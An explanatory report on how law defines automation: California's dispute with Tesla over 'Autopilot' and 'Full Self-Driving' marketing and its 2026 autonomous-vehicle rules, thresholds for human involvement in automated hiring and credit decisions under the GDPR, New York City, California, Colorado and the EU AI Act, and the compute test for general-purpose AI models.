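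Tesla had much of this information. Moore told the DMV that Tesla tracked each failure or deactivation, which he called a disengagement, and that it took video of these events and labelled them for its engineers.

Federal regulators have received some crash data since June 2021, when a NHTSA order began requiring manufacturers to report serious crashes involving level 2 systems. In 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of level 2 crashes in which a car was towed but nobody was injured and no airbag inflated, though it still requires them for level 3 and above. According to the Los Angeles Times, in May 2022 the agency was investigating 42 crashes of cars with some automation, 35 of them Teslas. These counts are weak evidence about relative safety because Tesla had far more such cars on the road than any other company, and nobody outside Tesla could correct for this without comparable reports.

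Under pressure from Lena Gonzalez, who chaired the state senate's transportation committee, the DMV said in January 2022 that it would "revisit" its position. Tesla later demonstrated the software to officials and objected to the DMV's outside experts, who included Smith and Shladover. In an email quoted in InsideEVs' *Tesla Gave FSD Beta Demo To California DMV*, a Tesla executive complained of receiving no assurance that "their bias does not influence DMV's treatment of Tesla". The DMV did not reclassify FSD, and in December 2025 it still described the product as driver assistance.

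### The case over the names

The DMV instead targeted the marketing. It had a rule against calling a car autonomous unless the car met the legal definition, and the Center for Auto Safety's *Letter to CA DMV on Tesla Autopilot* (2018) had urged it to apply that rule. But when the DMV charged Tesla in July 2022, it used the general law against untrue or misleading advertising by licensed manufacturers and dealers.

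The California DMV's *Accusation* (2022) sets out the charges against Tesla's dealer licence, and a parallel case concerned its manufacturing licence. The DMV cited the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", the sentence about trips with no action required, and a passage saying that buyers need only get in and tell the car "where to go". It alleged that this language went beyond branding and represented that the cars would operate as autonomous vehicles, which they could not do.

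Tesla's classification now worked against it, because the DMV needed to prove that the cars were not autonomous and Tesla had told it so for years. The DMV did not have to choose between Smith's functional and aspirational levels, or show what the software could do on a wet road at night.

Tesla had published a disclaimer that the features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". The DMV considered that the disclaimer contradicted the product names but did not correct the misleading impression they gave, and that it was itself misleading.

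According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023), Tesla also argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had waited too long, that the case violated its right to free speech, and that "capability" referred to the future. In June 2024, an administrative law judge, who hears cases that state agencies bring against licence holders, refused to dismiss the charges, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024).

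The hearing took place in July 2025, and the judge issued a proposed decision on 20 November. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* describes the reasoning. The judge considered the advertisements together with surveys asking people whether a Tesla marketed this way could drive itself, and treated the two names differently.

The judge found the name "Autopilot" ambiguous rather than "unambiguously false". Tesla had long maintained that the word referred to aircraft systems, which do much of the flying but still need a pilot. The judge thought a reasonable person could nevertheless believe that a car on Autopilot did not need constant attention, and found that Tesla had used the ambiguity to mislead while keeping some deniability.

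"Full Self-Driving", by contrast, was "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla, which was selling the package for $12,000 in May 2022, replied that no reasonable person would take the name literally. It also said that the sentence about trips with no action required was a description of its plans. The judge pointed out that Tesla had written the sentence in the present tense and had suggested elsewhere that only legal obstacles stood in the way of full autonomy.

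This test differs greatly from SAE's J3016, which is based on the role the designer intended for the driver. The judge considered what role a buyer would think the driver had, which an engineering standard cannot determine. The same question applies in American deception law more generally.

The judge proposed suspending both of Tesla's licences for 30 days, which Tesla called "draconian". The judge rejected compensation for customers because the case had not established how much they had lost. The DMV adopted the findings on 16 December 2025 but reduced the penalty. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the agency permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence, so Tesla's Fremont factory could keep operating. Tesla had 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days.

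Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep both licences. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) noted that the deadline coincided with Tesla's switch from selling FSD for a one-time $8,000 to offering it only by subscription at $99 a month. The order did not require Tesla to change the software or apply for a permit.

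Tesla had meanwhile sued the DMV. In its complaint, dated 13 February 2026, Tesla alleges that the DMV "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser and never proved that consumers were confused, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. Konnath (2026), in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*, reported that the company wants the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the order. Since the judge had survey evidence, the parties will probably argue over how much proof of confusion the law requires.

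Buyers have brought a separate class action in federal court, which a judge allowed to proceed in part in August 2025. The judge considered it reasonable to infer that almost everyone who spent thousands of dollars on one of the packages had looked at Tesla's description first, because Tesla sells them through its own website (quoted in Tushnet, 2025, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*).

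### The 2026 rules

The DMV finalised new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. Most attention went to heavy trucks, which California had previously excluded, but the DMV also rewrote the definition that Uber and Tesla had relied on.

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines an autonomous vehicle as one "capable or designed with the goal of" operating at level 3, 4 or 5. A prototype can therefore qualify because of its developer's goal, which is close to Smith's aspirational level. The rules also now refer to the 2021 edition of J3016, which includes a warning about supervised road tests.

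The manufacturer's statements are also no longer the only evidence. The DMV may use "any relevant information", such as demonstrations by the manufacturer, reports from other agencies and media sources. The agency added these examples after consulting on its first draft, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. An official could presumably compare a chief executive's interviews with the company's letters.

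The new definition is open to dispute because its first sentence still requires the vehicle to be capable of operating without human control or monitoring, and the design goal appears only in the second. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) describes an original proposal in which the goal wording also applied to operating without monitoring. A company could argue, as Uber did, that its prototype fails the first sentence, and that a vehicle must meet both. Tesla could add that its declared goal, at least in its letters, is a level 2 product. The DMV has the stronger argument, because a design goal that counted only for vehicles already capable of driving themselves would add nothing to the definition.

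Under the old clause, which appears in the California DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text* (2025), having the manufacturer's employee, contractor or designee on board to monitor a vehicle did not stop it from counting as autonomous. The final rules also changed this list to "a person", which could include a customer.

California's rule that a test driver must sit in the driver's seat matters for taxis with safety monitors. When Tesla launched its Robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee rode in the front passenger seat. In California that arrangement would require a driverless testing permit. A company testing an autonomous vehicle there may not charge its passengers. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the state's Public Utilities Commission also has its own requirements for robotaxis, which the DMV's rules leave unchanged.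 None of these rules apply to a level 2 car with a driver at the wheel, which can carry paying passengers much like any other hired car. Electrek complained in December 2025 that Tesla was claiming to run robotaxis in California with cars that were only level 2.

The DMV has also abolished the disengagement reports that Tesla never had to file. It concluded that they gave no meaningful insight into safety, because they mixed real failures with routine and precautionary interventions. Test drivers' takeovers now count only if they respond to a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably, so a takeover made before anything has gone wrong may not be counted. The new figure should be more informative, but companies will have to judge which takeovers qualify.

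### What the levels leave out

The main objection in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, a guide for engineers, is that a system counts as level 2 because its maker has declared that the person supervising it must keep it safe. Such a system may stop at traffic lights, turn at junctions and be indistinguishable in practice from a level 4 robotaxi. The industry calls these systems "level 2+", a category that J3016 does not contain. The supervisor is also often presumed responsible for a crash, so a company that stays at level 2 may avoid both the permit requirement and the blame.

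Analysts at S&P Global Mobility add that the step to level 3 is badly defined because it is unclear how much warning the system must give before the driver has to take over. Many carmakers have responded by treating level 2+ as a goal in itself, and others are concentrating on level 4. The difficulty of the handover would explain some of this even without regulation, but a law that starts at level 3 gives carmakers another reason to stay below it.

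SAE never offered the levels as a measure of safety. It describes J3016 as "descriptive and informative rather than normative" and says that the document imposes no requirements. One of the document's stated purposes is to answer "questions of scope" for people who write laws, and it has been useful for that. The DMV could write a permit rule without inventing its own vocabulary, and companies could tell where the boundary was even while they argued over which side they were on. In the advertising case, the parties agreed that the cars were level 2, so the judge did not have to resolve a technical dispute that might have lasted years.

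Design intent is a better trigger for testing rules than measured performance, provided that someone other than the designer can decide what the intent is. A rule that required a permit only once a car could drive a certain distance without help, for example, would exempt the least reliable prototypes, which most need trained drivers and crash reports.

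## Human involvement and the test of an automated decision

A level 2 driving system counts as driver assistance because a person is supposed to supervise it, however little that person does. Similarly, a loan officer or recruiter may approve whatever a computer recommends, so laws on automated decisions have to specify how much that person must contribute before the decision counts as theirs.

### "Solely" automated decisions in the GDPR

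The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented.

Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click "approve", even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and must consider all the relevant data. An inspector can check authority and competence fairly easily, but will find it harder to check whether the reviewer thought about a particular file, because careful and careless approvals leave the same entry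 in the records.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice (CJEU) had to apply Article 22 to a decision that involved two companies. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

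The judges derived three conditions from Article 22 and found that SCHUFA's scoring met them all:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
- The decision must be based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's computers produced the score automatically from personal data, so this was not in dispute.
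- The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan "in almost all cases". Because lenders drew "strongly" on the score, it significantly affected the applicant.

The CJEU applied "solely" to the making of the score, not the refusal of the loan. A bank employee may well have signed the refusal, but by then SCHUFA had already produced the score, which the CJEU treated as the decision. The CJEU based this reading on the purpose of the article. If only the bank's refusal were a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring logic, and the bank could not do so because it generally did not know that logic. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore prohibited unless one of the three exceptions applied, and the German court seriously doubted that German law provided one.

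As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks. The same score could be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to a bank that always follows it, but only information when it goes to a bank that does not. SCHUFA has no control over how banks use the score and may not know. The judges also gave no figure for how much a bank must rely on a score to do so "strongly".

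A regulator can't measure human involvement just by counting how often the loan officers' decisions match the score. If the two usually match, the officers may be deferring to the score, or they may be examining each file and reaching the same conclusion because the score is accurate. To find out which, someone would have to change the score while keeping the file the same, and see whether the officers' decisions change.

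In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured one racial group. Participants who had no AI, or an unbiased one, chose candidates from all groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured a group, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases. They were all free to ignore the recommendation, so the authority to overrule a computer is poor evidence that a person is exercising independent judgment. Professional recruiters have more at stake than study participants, though, and might resist biased recommendations more.

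### New York City's weighting rule

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for racial and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law applies to tools whose score, classification or recommendation is used to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making.

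In ordinary English, a ranking that a recruiter consults before every decision "substantially assists" the recruiter. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, adopted a much narrower definition in April 2023. A tool is covered only if the employer

- relies solely on its output,
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

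An earlier draft had "overrule or modify" in the last of these. The department deleted "or modify", which excluded cases where a recruiter moves a candidate up or down a few places because of the score.

The comparison of weights is a poor measure of influence, although it looks objective. If an employer considers ten criteria and gives the AI score 11% and the others slightly less than 10% each, the tool is covered. If the score and an interview each count for 49%, the tool is not covered, because its weight only equals that of another criterion. A criterion with a low weight can also have a large influence. If experience counts for 50%, a written test for 30% and the AI score for 20%, but the applicants all have similar experience and test results, the AI score decides the ranking almost by itself.

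Employers also apply this test to themselves in private. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit. Some of the other 373 may have broken the law, but others may have used no such tool, or used one and concluded that its score did not outweigh their other criteria. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

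The published audits are probably not typical either. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects members of one group, divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. American employment lawyers often treat a value below 0.8 as a warning sign. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain the good results, since an employer with a bad audit has a reason to decide that the law does not apply to it.

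The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025). The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in the two years after enforcement began in July 2023. Operators at the city's 311 helpline misrouted 75% of the auditors' test calls about these tools, so even people who suspected a breach might not have reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors may have been more thorough, and some of their findings may be wrong because they faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers. Still, a gap of this size suggests that officials do not yet have a test that different people can apply with the same result.

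### How California and Colorado moved the threshold

The California Privacy Protection Agency spent about two years on rules for automated decision-making technology (ADMT), and successive drafts required less and less of the human involved. Colorado's legislature passed a law in 2024 and replaced it in 2026, before it took effect.

| Text | When the technology is covered |
|---|---|
| California, draft of November 2023 | It makes or executes a decision, or "facilitates" human decision-making |
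| California, proposal of November 2024 | It executes a decision, or replaces or "substantially facilitates" human decision-making, for example as a key factor |
| California, final rules of September 2025 | It replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making |
| Colorado, 2024 act | It makes the decision or is a "substantial factor" in it |
| Colorado, 2026 act | Its output is a "non-de minimis factor" that affects the outcome |

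California's first draft rules covered a tool that ranks candidates for a recruiter, and the second draft probably did too. The final rules cover it only if the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These criteria resemble the European guidelines on "solely" and share their weakness, which is that knowledge and authority are easy to document but the review itself is not. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the ADMT rules.

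Colorado's 2024 act defined a "substantial factor" loosely, as one that assists in a decision and is capable of altering the outcome. Almost any score shown to a recruiter could meet that test. Elon Musk's x.AI challenged the act, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless x.AI's challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

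The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a summary of the state's new act, describes ADMT as technology that processes personal data to produce output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The act's duties apply only if the technology also "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or housing. The General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* expressly protects job applicants who live in Colorado.

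"De minimis" is a legal term for something too small to matter, so a non-de minimis factor could be quite minor. GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, notes that incidental, trivial and clerical uses fall outside the test. The privacy-law blog Byte Back (2026) notes that the definition does not mention the human's role, although three of the statute's sixteen examples of technologies that are not ADMT presume a person is involved in the analysis. If a recruiter carefully examines every file, the tool would fall outside California's rules but might still fall under Colorado's.

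CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, asked Colorado to move closer to California's approach by presuming that general-purpose AI tools do not trigger the act if "a human retains full decision authority", even when that person refers to the output. This test would be easy to apply, but the participants in Wilson's experiment also had full decision authority. Employers' concern about cost is reasonable, since a low threshold could require notices and record-keeping for uses that change hardly any outcomes.

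The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed draft rules on 11 August that left the threshold for material influence unsettled. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the office asked the public how it should define the term, and according to Byte Back it offered two alternative standards for comment. It scheduled a hearing for 26 October, according to Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots*. The definition matters to companies because the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. New York City's fines are capped at $500 for a first violation and rise to a maximum of $1,500.

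### The exemptions in the AI Act

The AI Act begins from the opposite end. Recruitment tools are high-risk by default because Annex III lists them, but Article 6(3) exempts any listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the system must be intended for at least one of four kinds of work:

- A narrow procedural task, such as scheduling interviews or checking a lawyer's bar membership against an official register.
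- Improving the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as flagging contradictions in a finished report. A system that proposes a substantially different answer does not qualify.
- Detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. An example is an audit of a company's past hiring for inconsistencies.
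- A preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions that apply to a benefits claim without analysing the claim itself.

These examples follow the draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. The guidelines were due by 2 February (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The compliance vendor Secure Privacy (2026) reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and said it would adopt the final version by the end of the year. No final version was known in early December, so the details may still change.

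None of these exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. The Act borrows the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work or reliability. Predicting how well someone would do a job is profiling, so almost any tool that assesses candidates will remain high-risk. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. The rule also covers profiling of people other than the candidates. In one of the European Commission's examples, a company uses AI to find inconsistencies in its hiring and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics in the process. The system would otherwise fit the exemption for detecting patterns, but it is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters.

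A human reviewer does not exempt a system either. The European Commission reasons that classification depends on what a system is for, which a reviewer does not change. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so if adding a reviewer were enough for an exemption, providers could leave the high-risk category by meeting one of its requirements. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or limited to improving finished work.

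The draft applies this strictly to hiring. A tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters may override it, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. The European Commission says it is enough that a system "appreciably influences" the process, for example by putting some applications first. A tool that writes job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter has already specified the tasks and qualifications, but high-risk if the tool works out the qualifications itself. The distinction is sensible, since qualifications determine who can apply, but it also means that adding a small feature can change a product's legal status.

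Providers assess for themselves whether their systems are exempt. They must record why an exemption applies and why the system does no profiling, and they must register the system in a public EU database before selling it. Registration makes exempt systems easier to find than in New York, where an employer that considers its tool exempt need not tell anyone. National authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

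### "Intended purpose" and systems that can do anything

The AI Act classifies a system before anyone uses it, so its classification depends on its intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, as specified in the provider's instructions, advertising, statements and technical documentation. This definition works well for a product sold as a CV-ranking tool but is harder to apply to a general assistant that can rank CVs, plan holidays and write software.

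Under the European Commission's draft, a provider cannot keep its system out of the high-risk category by forbidding recruitment use in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote that use. Limits on use must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials. If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

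This prevents an easy evasion, but it stretches the definition of intended purpose. The Act separates intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the European Commission itself describes as a use outside the intended purpose. A provider that never mentioned recruitment could argue that it did not intend that use, even if it could have foreseen it. The Commission can reply that a provider selling a tool for every office task has specified recruitment too. The Commission's argument is strong when the advertising promises help with "any" task and weaker when the provider only describes what the software can do.

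If the provider has convincingly excluded recruitment from the system's intended uses, responsibility can move to the customer. Under Article 25, a company that changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank its applicants could take on these duties without having developed anything. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when that happens.

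AI agents add another complication because they carry out a series of steps and can use other software. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. It argues that the Act assumes a system's boundaries and risks are reasonably stable once it is on sale. But an office might buy an agent to manage email and later tell it to find the five best applicants in the inbox.

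The European Commission partly addresses this by assessing linked components together. A developer cannot split a hiring agent into a module that extracts skills, another that compares them with the vacancy and a third that sorts the results, and claim that each performs a narrow task. If their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, they form one high-risk system. The rule applies to components that serve an intended high-risk purpose together, so it helps less when an agent assembles the steps itself for a purpose that its provider excluded.

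### Measuring "significant risk"

Article 6(3) seems to invite providers to estimate the probability and severity of the harm their systems could cause. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) examine whether anyone can calculate these, and warn of "risk hacking", in which a company chooses whichever method gives the lowest risk estimate.

The probability of harm depends on whether one measures it per application or over a year. Suppose that a CV-screening tool wrongly rejects one applicant in 10,000 because of a disability. The probability of harm is only 0.01% per application. But if the tool processes 200,000 applications a year, the expected number of such rejections is 20, and the probability of at least one is almost 100%.

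A provider can also benefit from collecting less data. Gasiola and colleagues explain that an analyst who relies only on observed frequencies would assign zero probability to a harm that has never appeared in the data. A cautious analyst would use an upper confidence limit instead. If a provider checks 300 applications and finds no wrongful rejections, the estimated rate is zero, but the upper limit at the usual 95% confidence level is about 1%.

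There is no unit for measuring how severe a harm is. Judges can sometimes put a monetary value on a violated right, as when an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose data it had unlawfully transferred to a third country. It is much less clear how to value damage to free expression or the rule of law. Gasiola and colleagues therefore suggest ranking harms by how seriously they interfere with rights.

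The simplest way to combine the two components is to multiply the probability of each possible harm by its severity and add up the results:

expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of a harmful event E, and s(E) is its severity. The formula needs a number for severity, but a ranking gives only the order of the harms. For example, system A might have a 30% chance of causing a mild harm and system B a 5% chance of causing a grave one. If mild, serious and grave harms score 1, 2 and 3, system A has the higher expected risk, at 0.30 against 0.15. If they score 1, 10 and 100, the order of the harms is unchanged, but system B is now far riskier, at 5 against 0.30. The person who chooses the scale can therefore decide which system counts as riskier.

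Multiplying severity by probability can also make a catastrophic harm look acceptable if it is improbable enough. Gasiola and colleagues find that the Act better fits a "severity-first" approach, in which regulators select uses that could cause severe harm and only then consider probability. Annex III can be read as that initial selection. Gasiola and colleagues would also balance the remaining risk against the system's benefits and the cost of regulating it, but a company could estimate those in its own favour too.

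The European Commission's draft largely avoids these calculations when classifying systems. It says that a system is exempt from the high-risk category if it meets one of the four conditions, with no separate assessment of whether it poses a significant risk. A provider therefore cannot obtain the exemption by estimating a low probability of harm. It can still describe an evaluation as "indexing" or "preparation", but an inspector can compare that description with what the software does, which is easier than disputing a probability. The draft still requires some judgment, because the conditions must be read in light of whether the system materially influences the outcome. Providers of high-risk systems will also have to estimate risks later, when they decide which safeguards are adequate.

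### One CV-screening tool under each law

Suppose a retailer with shops in Europe, New York City, California and Colorado buys a tool that gives each CV a score from 0 to 100. The retailer could use the tool to reject everyone who scores below 60 without anyone reading their CVs. Or a recruiter could read every application and weight the score at 30%, experience at 40% and a written test at 30%. The last column of the table covers a simpler product that only puts the information from CVs into a searchable database.

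| Law | Automatic rejection below 60 | Recruiter reads everything; score counts for 30% | Database only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Covered; prohibited unless an exception applies | Probably not covered, unless the recruiter in practice nearly always follows the score | Not covered |
| New York City | Covered | Not covered, because experience has more weight | Not covered |
| California | Covered | Not covered, if the recruiter understands the score, reviews the file and can change the result | Not covered |
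| Colorado | Covered | Probably covered, because 30% is hardly trivial | Probably not covered |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk | High-risk | Exempt, but the provider must document and register it |

Under the AI Act, the answer is the same in the first two columns because the Act classifies the product the provider sells, regardless of how each customer uses it. Under the other laws, the answer depends on how the retailer uses the score. The European Commission lists the database as exempt, but it describes the database's work as a narrow procedural task while citing the paragraph on preparatory tasks. It will presumably correct this error in the final version.

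The middle column is also the least stable. If 2,000 people apply for a Christmas job, the recruiter may start at the top of the ranking and stop after 100. The score alone has then eliminated the other 1,900, which moves the retailer into the first column under the GDPR and the rules of New York City and California, even though its software and written hiring policy have not changed. The rejected applicants cannot tell that nobody read their CVs.

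## "General purpose" in the EU AI Act

A provider's intended purpose doesn't reliably predict how people will use a large language model, so the AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose AI models that apply regardless of use. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

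### A definition without a measure

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model is one that has "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Other developers must also be able to integrate it into a variety of systems. The article cites self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting missing parts of its training data, only as an example, so a model trained in another way can qualify. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

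The Act does not define "significant generality" or "competently", or explain how to count tasks. Translating from French and translating from German could count as one task or two. A model may attempt hundreds of tasks and do most of them badly. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the definition received heavy criticism when the final text came out.

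Recital 98 suggests that a model is general enough if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained with self-supervision on "a large amount of data", but it does not define "large". Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example because they can produce text, audio, images or video for many purposes. As Pinsent Masons pointed out, the Act sets no compute threshold for general-purpose models, although it does set a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for presuming that a model has the capabilities associated with systemic risk.

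### From 10²² to 10²³ operations

The Commission filled the gap with its own compute threshold. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed one version in April, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contained a different one in July.

| | Draft, April 2025 | Final guidelines, July 2025 |
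|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²² FLOP | More than 10²³ FLOP |
| What the model can generate | Text or images | Language (as text or speech), or images or video from text |
| Effect of meeting the test | Rebuttable presumption that the model is general-purpose | "Indicative criterion", with exceptions |
| Model that writes only code | Meets the test, but probably too narrow | Code counts as text; no example |
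| Modification that creates a new provider or model | More than about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, even by the original developer | More than a third of the original model's compute, and only by someone else |

The threshold rose tenfold because officials changed the sample of models they based it on. They had looked at how much compute developers typically use for models with about a billion parameters, and several of their examples were below 10²³ operations. They later removed those examples as unrepresentative after noticing that academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. The threshold therefore reflects what commercial developers were doing in 2025. The European Commission cites no evidence that models become general at around 10²³ operations, and calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

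Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, notes that the final version no longer mentions presumptions. The Commission probably dropped them because a presumption shifts the burden of proof to the company, which non-binding guidelines can hardly do. But it missed one in the passage on modified models, which still describes 10²³ as the threshold for a model "being presumed to be" general-purpose.

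Officials have also differed in how firmly they state the test. On the day of publication, the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) presented it as a rule without mentioning exceptions, but the Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as "not an absolute rule". A small developer that read only the news item could easily conclude that a model just under the threshold was safe, but the guidelines do not say that.

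### How to estimate training compute

For many language models, a provider can estimate compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processes during training. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct the parameters, which gives the factor of six.

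A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP,

which is slightly above the threshold. With 15 trillion tokens, the same model would need 9 × 10²² and fall below it.

The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. A provider can instead multiply the number of chips by the training time in seconds, each chip's maximum speed and the share of that speed achieved. The European Commission does this for an image generator trained for 200,000 chip-hours. With chips running at 50% of their maximum speed of 300 trillion operations per second, training takes about 1.1 × 10²³ operations. Estimates may be off by up to 30%, so a provider that reports 9 × 10²² operations in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10²³.

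The guidelines' examples fit recital 98 poorly. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters, almost four times the recital's one billion, but fails the compute test because training it on 3.3 trillion tokens took only 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Model C has only 600 million parameters but passes, at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. Model G passes after processing the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. The formula gives repeated data the same weight as new data, although repeating a dataset 164 times is unlikely to make a model as versatile as training it on 164 different datasets of the same size.

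### Large models that are still too narrow

A model that passes the test is "exceptionally" not general-purpose if it lacks significant generality or can't competently perform a wide range of tasks. A model below the threshold can also count as general-purpose in exceptional cases. A company still has to interpret the undefined words in Article 3(63) to apply either exception.

The European Commission gives examples of specialised models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. A speech transcriber passes the test because it generates text, but it is too narrow to count as general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. The same applies to a model that reads text aloud or one that composes songs with lyrics. Chess and weather models fail the test because they generate neither language nor pictures from text.

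One example comes close to explaining "competently". A sound-effects model can produce speech, but the speech is inconsistent even over a brief conversation. The Commission treats this as a sign that the model may be good only at sound effects. So producing language is not enough, though the Commission does not say how good the language has to be.

Another example seems to be left over from the April draft. According to the guidelines, a model that sharpens images meets the test because it "can generate images". That was true under the draft, but the final test requires a model to generate images from text, which a sharpening model does not do. Either way, the model is too narrow to count as general-purpose.

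### When a modified model gets a new provider

Companies often train an existing model further, for example on medical records or in another language. The Commission considers such a company a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

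The draft's fixed limit of 3 × 10²¹ was very high for a small model but much easier to reach with a large one, because training a model with more parameters on the same data takes more compute. A relative limit corrects for this. Few companies were affected under either limit. In April 2025, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) reported that no publicly available model met the draft's limit, and the final guidelines state that few modifications are expected to qualify for now.

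A new provider normally has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the added training data. The duties are wider if the original model posed systemic risk.

Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original model's compute, the European Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and about 3.3 × 10²² otherwise. These fallback values can be much stricter than the main rule. For example, if the original took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and is not a systemic-risk model, a modifier who knows this can use up to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP without becoming a provider. A modifier who has to use the fallback value takes on a provider's duties at about a ninetieth of that amount.

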